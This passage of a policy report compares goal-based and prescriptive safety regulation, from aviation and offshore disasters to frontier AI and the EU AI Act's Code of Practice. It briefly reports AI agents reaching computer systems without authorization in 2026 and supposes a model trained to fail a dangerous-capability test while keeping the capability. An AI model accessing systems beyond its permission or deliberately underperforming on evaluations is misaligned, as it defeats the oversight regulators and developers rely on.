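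Boeing had rated the effect of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major" rather than hazardous or catastrophic. That rating determined which safety requirements the rest of the design had to meet, because the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single failures apply only to catastrophic effects.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement of the tail, counter it with the normal controls and follow a procedure they had memorised. Boeing based these assumptions on FAA guidance. An advisory circular on flight testing then in force stated, "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce the forces on the controls.

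Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would have moved it. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that would have triggered MCAS, so its test pilots didn't get the other warnings that such a sensor produces. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts told the crew that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that neither of the crews that crashed responded as Boeing had assumed. Nor did the crew on the Indonesian aeroplane's previous flight, though they eventually switched off the electric trim that MCAS was using and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched it off too, but by then the aeroplane was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls.

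The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It also criticised the FAA's guidance for allowing the assumptions without giving clear direction on such alerts. The gap had been known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method was available to estimate the probability of human error with a given design.

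Assumptions that a regulator has approved tend to get less scrutiny than those a firm has to defend, so one mistake can affect many products. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions on all its models. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require a review of all other US-certified airliners, and to alert foreign regulators who might have relied on similar guidance.

The simulator tests are better evidence of poor assessment than of a flaw in the structure. FAA guidance let manufacturers rely on pilots on several conditions, including that the manufacturers design warnings and controls to minimise crew errors, and it left Boeing free to simulate the faulty sensor. Endsley, a specialist in how people work with machines, told a congressional committee that both the NTSB and an international review by aviation authorities had identified neglect of human factors. A more prescriptive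 rule might not have prevented the mistake either. The binding regulations already assumed that a crew could counter certain failures without exceptional skill, so the FAA could easily have written the same optimistic assumption into a more detailed rule.

The NTSB made seven recommendations, which included developing better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then revising the regulations and guidance to require those methods.

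### Prescriptive regimes fail too

Critics of goal-based regulation need to show that prescriptive rules would have done better. Piper Alpha exploded under a regime with detailed regulations on matters such as firefighting equipment and emergency procedures. Paterson describes the regulators as in a race they could not realistically win, because the industry knew more than they did and its technology kept changing.

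The United States had a prescriptive offshore regime when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The disaster led to calls for the United States to adopt British-style safety cases. According to Paterson's summary, law professor Rena Steinzor argued instead that BP's experience with safety cases in the North Sea may have contributed to the attitude to risk behind the disaster. Her claim is difficult to test because BP was operating under American rules at the time.

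These two disasters don't prove that prescriptive rules are worse. The British and American agencies that regulated the safety of oil production also promoted it, and inspection on Piper Alpha was superficial. A better regulator might have made the prescriptive rules work. The same argument applies to the failures at Grenfell and in New Zealand, where weak inspection makes it hard to tell how much the rules could have achieved.

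### When goals with guidance work

A handful of disasters cannot establish a general pattern, especially since investigators study failures much more closely than uneventful successes. But the cases differ in a few ways that probably matter more than whether a rule prescribed a method or a result.

One factor is whether a competent assessor can refuse approval. By the end of March 1995, HSE had raised 13 issues that offshore operators had to resolve before it would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. Operators responded by installing new equipment, analysing hazards more rigorously and improving the fire protection of escape routes. HSE thought that companies' expectation of scrutiny might have been as valuable as the scrutiny itself. New Zealand's certifiers could also refuse approval, but they risked losing customers if they did. An assessor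 therefore needs independence and enough time as well as expertise.

The evidence also has to match the way the system will fail in real use. Boeing tested its assumptions, but without the alerts that would confuse a real crew. At Grenfell, small tests on the surface of a panel revealed little about how a complete wall would burn, and the test that would have revealed more was optional. A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying which conditions a test must reproduce, for both published and alternative methods, while leaving the design open.

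Guidance needs an owner who is required to act on warnings that it is inadequate. Both the FAA and the British government had such warnings years before people died and had the legal power to revise their guidance. A fixed review date would have helped, but the NRC's ten-year cycle for nuclear guides would be too slow after a failed fire test. Incidents and failed tests should therefore automatically trigger a review, with a deadline for either changing the guidance or publishing the reasons for keeping it.

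Someone also has to remain responsible for meeting the goal. Offshore operators had to show that their own installations were safe, and could face prosecution if they didn't follow the procedures in their safety case. At Grenfell, the architect, contractors and fire consultants each assumed someone else was checking the cladding. A regulator can make one firm answerable for the whole system, including the parts its suppliers designed.

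Finally, governments understand some dangerous practices well enough to ban them outright. Once a government knows that a type of cladding spreads fire up tall buildings, it gains little by letting developers argue for exceptions.

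## Do the reasons for separating rules from guidance hold for frontier AI?

A regulator that pairs goals with guidance does less work in writing the law and keeping it current, but more work in judging whether each firm complies. Whether this is worthwhile for frontier AI depends on how many cases the regulator must judge, how quickly the best methods change, and whether officials can tell a good safety argument from a bad one.

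### Writing costs and application costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed this trade-off in terms of cost. A "standard" here means a broad legal test, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", not a technical standard. A rule such as "drive no faster than 70 miles per hour" typically costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the right speed in advance. A broad test costs more to apply, because each driver has to decide what is reasonable and a court may have to decide again after an accident. If the same situation comes up millions of times, it is cheaper for lawmakers to do the work once. If it comes up rarely, writing the rule may cost more than it saves.

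The same reasoning extends to guidance. The figures in this example are invented, and the unit could be, say, $100,000. Suppose a prescriptive rule on model security costs 10 to write and 1 each time a firm and the regulator apply it to a case. A bare goal costs 2 to write but 3 per case, because the firm has to work out what the goal requires and the regulator has to judge the answer from scratch. A goal with guidance costs 5 to write and 1.5 per case, since most firms follow the guidance and a few argue for a different approach.

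| Number of cases | Prescriptive rule | Bare goal | Goal with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| 50 | 60 | 152 | 80 |

The goal with guidance costs least when there are between 2 and 10 cases. With fewer cases, writing the guidance costs more than it saves. With more, the rule's low cost per case outweighs its high drafting cost.

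Now suppose the law covers 12 firms, each firm has one case a year, and the law lasts for ten years. That makes 120 cases. If the text never has to be rewritten, the rule costs 130, the goal with guidance 185 and the bare goal 362, so the rule is by far the cheapest. But if security methods change so fast that the regulator needs a new rule every year, drafting costs 100 instead of 10, and the rule's total rises to 220. The bare goal still costs 362, because "prevent theft of model weights" doesn't go out of date. For the goal with guidance, only the guidance has to be rewritten. If drafting the goal costs 2 of the original 5 units and drafting the guidance costs 3, ten editions of the guidance cost 30 and the total is 212, slightly less than the rule's.

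That margin disappears above about 14 cases a year. If each of the 12 firms releases three models a year and must show compliance for each, the rule is cheaper again, at 460 against 572. So the small number of frontier developers, which people often cite as a reason for flexible regulation, is a weak reason by itself. A regulator could keep the number of cases down by approving a developer's method once and letting the developer use it on later models, much as the FDA's change control plans let a manufacturer update its software without a new submission.

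These totals leave out the harm that a bad text can cause. A rule that is a year out of date may be cheap to apply and still leave model weights unprotected. On the other hand, Kaplow notes that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A developer that can't tell what a bare goal requires may do too little. Guidance reduces this problem if the regulator publishes it before the developer has to act.

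Kaplow also separates when the law gets its content from how detailed that content is. Lawmakers can write a rule with many exceptions, and a court can apply a broad test crudely. Comparing a one-line rule with a subtle case-by-case judgement therefore doesn't show that rules always cover the wrong cases. A security rule with different measures for different kinds of model would fit better than a single list, but would take more work to write and revise.

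### How specific, and who decides?

The example assumes that a regulator can find the right answer by spending 10 units, but for some AI risks, perhaps nobody knows it yet. Schuett and colleagues therefore propose two sets of questions for policymakers to ask about each requirement separately, since a single law can be vague on one subject and exact on another.

Policymakers use one set of questions to decide how specific a requirement should be at most: how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far firms' incentives already match the public interest. A highly specific requirement makes sense if the risk and the remedy are clear, and may also make sense if firms would exploit any freedom they were given.

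The other set determines whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. It covers who has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating and how slow updates are, whose incentives match the goal, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise the result. For example, a standards body might know more than a regulator, but industry might dominate it and write requirements that suit itself.

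Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine practices for developers' safety policies, listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The government did not require or recommend any particular combination of them, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. The document was closer to plain advice than to a means of compliance because it was not tied to a binding requirement. Schuett and colleagues, however, treated the practices as possible legal duties.

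| Practice | How specific a duty should be | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Abstract for now | Developers, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract for now | Developers, with independent testers involved |
| Reporting information about models and incidents | Quite specific | Regulators |
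| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software flaws; more from standards bodies and developers for AI flaws |
| Marking AI-generated material | Fairly specific where existing standards fit | Standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
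| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Government institutes for the main topics, researchers and developers for the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies could set objectives but should leave the techniques to developers |
| Checking training data | Quite abstract for now | Mostly developers, though standards bodies could recommend practices |

The framework is presented as a coarse tool, with many of these positions marked as uncertain, but the contrast between testing and reporting is informative. Regulators in many industries collect information, and the categories of information a government would want from an AI developer are fairly clear. Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder, because a model may have abilities that a simple question doesn't reveal. Testers have to bring them out by giving the model tools, rewording the instructions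 or training it further, a process called *elicitation*. The best approach differs between models, and a developer's own staff usually know their model best.

Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with binding high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely supervise how developers interpret them. A developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and some officials might work permanently in its offices. Independent testers would check the model and audit whether the developer had followed its own policies. Governments would urgently build their expertise. The regime would probably become more rule-based as good practices emerged.

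American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific requirements towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues explain that regulators initially had more relevant expertise than industry because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. AI regulators are starting with less expertise than industry.

This work supports binding goals more strongly than it supports detailed official guidance, because it recommends that most voluntary standards stay fairly abstract too. It argues that nobody outside the companies can yet write good detailed standards on subjects such as elicitation. A regulator can reply that an error in guidance does less damage than an error in a rule, since a firm may depart from guidance. In the Grenfell case, however, many in the industry treated guidance as the law.

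### Do the assumptions still hold?

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. They wrote in mid-2024, and AI has changed a lot since then.

The reasons for separating rules from guidance depend on the risks being poorly understood and evolving quickly. The speed is hard to dispute. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was once the most widely used measure of frontier models. According to *Certified Safe*, a leading model from before 2020 scored 32.4%, while guessing would have scored 25%. By 2024 a Google model had reached 90%, about the same as the estimated score of human experts. Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on harder benchmarks and evaluation suites. If a law requires developers to run a named test and every new model gets nearly full marks, developers learn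 almost nothing by complying. If the law requires extra safeguards above a certain score, the test can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

Our understanding of the risks has improved more unevenly. In 2026, developers reported that their AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running programs, had reached real computer systems without authorization. Schuett and colleagues judge whether a risk is well understood partly by asking whether experts can describe the chain of events that leads to harm. Experts can largely do this for unauthorized access: an agent has a task, tools for acting on computers, and a route to a machine it has no permission to use. It may still be unclear why an agent takes that route, but a regulator can write requirements about closing it without knowing why. The assumption that the risks are poorly understood therefore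 holds for many catastrophic risks but is getting weaker for unauthorized access.

The authors also assumed that many safety practices are at an early stage. This still seems right for capability tests, which have to change whenever models outgrow them. It is less true of security, where RAND has defined five levels of protection and the European Commission's Code describes measures in some detail. This detail shows that experts can now write down more than a general principle, at least for security, though it doesn't prove that the measures work.

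The assumption that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices is plausible, because they employ many leading safety researchers, pay well, and can give those researchers unrestricted access to their models. Schuett and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that OpenAI developed for training models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers then relied on it heavily to make models refuse harmful requests. By 2024 some research suggested that changing a model's internal representation of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule that required the older technique would have given developers little reason to look for the newer one. The assumption is weaker for security, because the national security community has far more experience of defending against hostile states, some of it secret.

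The paper assumes that developers' interests differ from the public's. Competition pushes a company to spend too little on safety when other people would bear much of the harm. Developers chose to report their agents' unauthorized access in 2026, which counts against the most cynical version of this view. But this is weak evidence of good incentives, because the public can't tell from voluntary reports how many incidents companies kept quiet or failed to notice. Self-reporting also has a poor record in other industries, including defence contracting.

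Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that bad incentives could favour either specific rules or broad goals. A company that wants to cut corners may interpret a broad goal as leniently as it can, but it may also look for loopholes in a specific rule. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to fail a specified test for a dangerous capability without removing the capability. If the requirement were a broad goal, that test result would not excuse the developer, but the regulator would still have to discover the trick.

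Another assumption was that regulators have limited expertise and information. They now have more of both. The UK turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the US and Japan created similar bodies. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office can read signatories' unredacted safety frameworks, although this does not guarantee that it can find mistakes in them. Frontier AI regulators deal with far fewer firms than the American chemical-security programme did, so a backlog like that programme's is less likely, but each submission may be much harder to assess.

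The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging developers' practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues think that assessing a practice is significantly easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. Assessing is plausibly easier when a good practice is easy to recognise. For example, an official who could not design an encryption system might still confirm that a developer uses a well-tested one.

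It is less plausible for elicitation. Suppose a developer reports that its model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus. To judge whether the developer tried hard enough, an official has to know what a better attempt would have found, which takes much the same skill as writing the test. If governments lack the expertise to specify good tests, as the paper argues, they may also lack the expertise to notice bad ones. Independent testers can prove that the developer's tests were inadequate by getting dangerous instructions out of the model. If they fail, the model may be safe, or they may also have missed the right approach. An official can therefore be more confident in rejecting a weak case than in approving a strong one.

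The final assumption was that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The leading companies had millions of customers and valuations in the billions, and *Certified Safe* reports that the most expensive models already cost over $100 million to train in 2024. A company that size can afford lawyers and safety staff. A new competitor may find the uncertainty harder to bear, as small firms did under flexible security rules in other industries. Uncertainty also affects people outside the company, because a model may stay in use while its developer and a regulator spend a year disagreeing about what "acceptable risk" means.

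### The case for specific requirements now

If regulators struggle to judge developers' arguments, they could settle more of the requirements themselves. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers should need the regulator's approval to release a frontier model. The process would apply to any model whose planned training computation exceeds a large threshold. Before training, the developer would submit details of the model, a timeline and estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and show that it had put agreed security measures in place. During training, the regulator would write a list of conditions for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before approving the release.

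The proposal calls for requirements that are "demonstrable, specific, and comprehensive". A condition such as "the model shall be safe" fails because no experiment could show that it is met. "The model shall not help an untrained person make a listed pathogen" is better, since testers could compare people who use the model with people who don't. But to guarantee that the model is ready for release, a set of such conditions would have to cover every serious danger. *Certified Safe* lists writing that set and designing reliable experiments for each condition as major unsolved challenges, and urges policymakers to begin now.

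*Certified Safe* is closer to a goal-based approach than it sounds. The regulator would specify results, and the developer would propose how to demonstrate them, as an aircraft manufacturer does in a certification plan. Schuett and colleagues also suggest safety cases before release. The two proposals differ mainly over who should decide what "safe enough" means. Under broad principles, the developer first proposes a definition and the regulator criticises it, whereas *Certified Safe* would have the regulator commit to a list of required results.

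*Certified Safe* opens with a historical case for independent scrutiny. In 1937 the American drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common medicine. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody at the company had tested whether it was toxic. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

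The episode shows how badly a firm can choose its own tests when nobody checks them. It is weaker evidence about how specific the law should be, because the 1938 requirement was itself quite broad. The regulator's powers mattered too. At first it had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly outside the US, Congress gave it 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

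A more general argument for specific requirements is that they are easier to enforce. Suppose the law requires "adequate" safeguards against misuse, and an official thinks a developer's filters are too weak. The developer replies that stronger filters would block thousands of legitimate users and that its internal data show little misuse. The official can't easily tell whether the reply is honest, because the developer holds the data, employs the people who understand them, and knows its own costs. If the law instead required developers to keep usage logs for a year and let an outside team test the filters every three months, the official would only have to check whether they had done so.

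Supporters of broad goals have a good answer to part of this. The law can put the burden of proof on the developer and let officials inspect data and interview staff. These measures stop a developer from winning simply because it knows more, but they don't help an official who can't interpret the data. A regulator that rejects everything it doesn't understand could block safe models as well as dangerous ones.

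Even if it is well enforced, a list of specific requirements written today will probably omit some danger that appears next year, and a developer that has met every item can claim to have done its duty. The UK government faced a version of this problem in 2023, when it suggested that developers define risk thresholds in terms of observations so specific that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed one. But it doubted that anyone could yet write tests that would reliably detect every known risk, and advised developers to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings as well. It also suggested setting lower warning thresholds, so that a developer acts before its model reaches the level that worries it.

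The same law can therefore use both approaches. A broad duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low would cover dangers that nobody has listed, while specific duties would apply where the regulator already knows what it wants developers to do. Reporting is the clearest example of where a specific duty fits, because a developer would gain little by proposing an alternative to prompt, truthful reports. A law could require a developer to tell the regulator within three days whenever one of its agents enters a system without authorization, and to keep the agent's logs. Officials could impose this duty before they knew how to prevent such incidents, and the reports would help them write better guidance on prevention.

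A regulator could make other requirements specific one at a time. In the cost example, with 12 cases a year, a rule is cheaper than guidance if its text stays usable for more than about 14 months. A reporting duty should last much longer than that, but a named test of model capabilities may not. Before turning guidance into a rule, the regulator could check how often it has had to revise the guidance and whether any firm has shown that a different method works better.

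## How does the EU AI Act separate its duties from its Code of Practice?

The EU AI Act imposes broad duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice describes in detail how to meet them. A company may use other methods, but it has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, so there is still little evidence of how it treats companies that depart from the Code.

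### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission, as a rough test, counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, lists four duties. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

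Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission of such a model.

Most of these duties leave the method open. For security, the Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (SpringLex, 2024). A provider can't tell from this whether to prepare for amateur hackers or foreign intelligence agencies. The Act is more prescriptive about disclosing training content than about preventing a catastrophe, since the summary of that content must follow a template from the AI Office.

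### Does the Code give a presumption of conformity?

Articles 53 and 55 offer providers the same three ways to show that they comply.

| Route | What the provider does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Meets the standard, once the EU has published one | Presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers |
| Code of Practice | Signs the Code and follows it | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
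| Alternative adequate means | Uses its own methods and explains why they are enough | The Commission assesses them |

Commentators disagree about the effect of following the Code. CSET describes this effect as a presumption of conformity. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) more cautiously calls the Code the default and straightforward means of demonstrating compliance.

The Act's wording supports the cautious reading that codes of practice and harmonised standards have different legal effects. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the text, which lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A separate sentence grants the presumption of conformity and mentions only standards. Lawmakers could have covered both in the same sentence if they had wanted them to have the same effect.

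The European Commission interprets the Act in the same way. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) expressly contrast harmonised standards, which give the presumption of conformity, with codes of practice, which don't. The guidelines can't override the courts, but on this point they match the wording of the law.

Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. That doesn't rule out a presumption of compliance, because a presumption isn't conclusive either. A presumption would change the starting point of an investigation. Suppose a company follows the Code, but the AI Office suspects that its tests missed a dangerous capability. With a presumption, the AI Office would have to assume that the company complied until it could show otherwise. Without one, it can weigh the company's adherence alongside the other evidence.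 The Commission would still need to establish a breach before imposing a fine.

CSET's reading describes daily practice more accurately. The Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. But this focus is an enforcement policy, which the Commission could change without amending the Act.

The Code could have become stronger under the original Act, which let the Commission approve a code through a further legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It was unclear what this would have meant for companies that hadn't signed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced the paragraph containing this power with one that doesn't mention it. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55,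 taking account of the opinion of a board of national representatives, and publishes its assessment. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, which presumably now means one that the Commission has found adequate.

Providers may also rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard replaces it. The Act doesn't specify what happens if a standard covers only some of the duties. If the first standard dealt only with cybersecurity, for example, providers could reasonably keep using the Code for model evaluation, but a strict reader could argue that they could no longer rely on any of it.

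### How the Safety and Security chapter is built

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters explain Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter explains Article 55. The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, each listed with the articles it is based on. Measures explain how to carry out each commitment, and four appendices add technical detail.

The commitments largely follow the order of a company's work. The company writes a safety framework, identifies the risks of a particular model, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and assesses the risks again. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, highlights four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies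 must also look for other systemic risks their model could pose.

Before putting a model on the market, the company writes a *Model Report* for the AI Office. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, it might argue that its model is safe because only vetted laboratories can use its biology features, and acknowledge that this argument would fail if everyone could use them.

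The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help the AI Office see why a model scored low. A model might fail a hacking test because it can't hack, because it refused to try, or because a software bug prevented it from using its tools.

Companies can skip some of this work for a model that is similar to one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks, apart from immaterial differences, and the company must not foresee it causing harm in any materially different way. This reduces the number of full assessments, which matters because flexible regulation costs more as the number of cases grows.

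### From Article 55 to twenty business days

Model evaluation shows how the text becomes more specific at each level.

| Level | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing | Binding law |
| Commitment 3 | Analyse each systemic risk that the company has identified | Voluntary commitment |
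| Measure 3.2 | Run evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour | Voluntary commitment |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give qualified testers adequate access, information, time and resources | Voluntary commitment |
| Example in Appendix 3.4 | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods | An illustration of "adequate time" |

The 20 days cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing bugs, running the tests and analysing the results. They apply to the company's own team and, through Appendix 3.5, to independent outside evaluators. A company that gives outside evaluators 20 days of access but takes two weeks to answer their technical questions may therefore not have given them adequate time.

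Suppose a developer gives an outside team 12 business days to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. This doesn't automatically violate the Act, which doesn't specify a number of days. It doesn't automatically depart from the Code either, because the Code's 20 days are an example and a well-prepared team reusing an existing test might need less. But the Model Report has to describe the resources the evaluators received, so the AI Office can see the shorter period and ask for a reason. If the developer's only reason is that it wanted to release the model before a competitor, it will have trouble arguing that the time was adequate.

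Appendix 3 also requires testers' elicitation to at least match what the relevant misusers could do. If criminals could realistically retrain the model to remove its refusals, testers can't just ask the ordinary version dangerous questions and record that it refused to answer. The Code also suggests giving testers a version with as few safety measures as possible.

A company must use outside evaluators unless its model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. If it couldn't find anyone, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also gives companies less reason to help increase the supply.

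### Results, methods and "appropriate" measures

The chapter mixes the types of requirement that regulators in other industries use.

| What the text fixes | Example | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| A result | Prevent anyone from copying unreleased model weights to unmanaged devices without authorisation | The method, if it justifies departing from the listed one |
| A procedure | Check every six months or more often who has access to the weights | Very little |
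| An "appropriate" level | Include a safety margin that suits the risk | How large the margin is |

The security appendix comes closest to aviation's acceptable means of compliance. It pairs each objective with one or more methods. To prevent unauthorised access to stored weights, for example, a company should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect secrets. A company may replace most of the listed methods with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but it must justify them in the Model Report.

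A company can therefore depart from one of the Code's methods and still follow the Code. If it stores its keys on a different kind of secure hardware, it keeps the benefits of signing and doesn't have to defend its whole safety programme from scratch. It also doesn't need prior approval for the change. However, the AI Office may later disagree that the alternative works as well. Unlike an aviation inspector, the Office has no duty to accept even the listed method as sufficient.

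For evaluations, the Code mostly relies on the phrase "at least state-of-the-art" instead of naming tests. This standard rises as the science improves, so the Code doesn't have to change every time a benchmark becomes too easy for new models. A recital allows a simpler method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. But a company has to work out what the state of the art is, and it might release a model before learning that the AI Office had a better test in mind.

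"Appropriate" is even harder to apply. The Code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and to include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. But it doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach different decisions because one accepts a risk that the other considers too high, and both could write a detailed justification.

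### Companies that don't sign

Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported that July. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code for the duties that chapter covers. xAI must therefore show its compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. Companies may sign or withdraw at any time.

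The Commission expects companies that don't follow the Code to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act. It suggests a *gap analysis*, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. Suppose a company uses a separate internal team instead of outside evaluators, and pays independent researchers for each dangerous capability they discover after release. In its gap analysis, the company would state that it has no outside evaluation and argue that the internal team and the payments are at least as likely to reveal problems. An obvious weakness of this argument is that the researchers would start looking only after release.

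The Commission warns that companies that do not sign the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It says it will know less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model after release. This is reasonable to a point, since an unfamiliar method takes longer to understand. But the prospect of extra requests also gives companies a reason to sign, even if they think their own method is better.

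The route is less clear than its equivalent in aviation, because the Commission's guidelines don't include a similar approval procedure or a deadline for a decision. A company can therefore use an alternative immediately but may wait a long time to learn whether it was good enough.

There seems to be no public account of how Meta demonstrates compliance. The Act protects trade secrets in the documents that providers submit, so the Commission may never publish one. Without one, outsiders can't compare what the AI Office asks of Meta with what it asks of signatories, which makes it hard to tell whether the alternative route works.

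### The first binding requests for information

For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand information, test models itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after these powers took effect. Providers must answer them, and the Commission can fine those that ignore them or give misleading answers. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's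 most advanced models.

The Code covers both independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. Article 55 doesn't list either as a separate duty, although both are relevant to assessing risk, so the Code seems to be influencing what the AI Office asks about. Without the recipients' names, we can't tell whether the AI Office was checking signatories' promises or asking other companies how they managed without the same measures.

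The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, but an official needs much more expertise to decide whether a company looked hard enough for dangerous capabilities. The AI Office can therefore pursue missing summaries on a large scale, while the safety requests will probably require many individual judgements.

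The AI Office's requests for information show that it is willing to use its powers. They are not findings that a company broke the law, and they don't show how strictly the Office will interpret words such as "adequate".

### Guidance on the guidance

Signatories still need to know what the Code's broader phrases mean in practice. The AI Office may issue further guidance on the Code, and a Signatory Taskforce lets signatories discuss how to apply it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows what a framework might look like for a hypothetical developer. The example draws mainly on the Code, and secondarily on existing company policies and Californian law. A new developer could use the example as a starting point, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a company any legal benefit for copying it.

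The European Commission's most detailed explanation of a single commitment is *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026. It covers Commitment 8, which requires companies to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people enough resources, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The study focuses on the allocation of responsibilities because it identifies that part as most in need of clarification.

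The Code divides risk management into four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk of cyberattacks, and the executive in charge of a model might own it. A central risk team could help that executive and monitor the results, while internal auditors check whether everyone is doing their job. The separation matters because an executive who earns a bonus for releasing the model on time shouldn't be the only person deciding whether it is safe.

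The study interprets the commitment using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text, much as a court would interpret a statute. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for companies and provides a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

The documents form a chain like the one for aircraft software, in which only the law at the top is binding. A checklist is useful to a company that has never set up an internal audit team. But if the AI Office starts asking every company about each item, the checklist could become the standard in practice, even though neither lawmakers nor the Code's signatories agreed to it. The AI Office could reduce this risk by telling companies which items follow from the Code and which are only suggestions.

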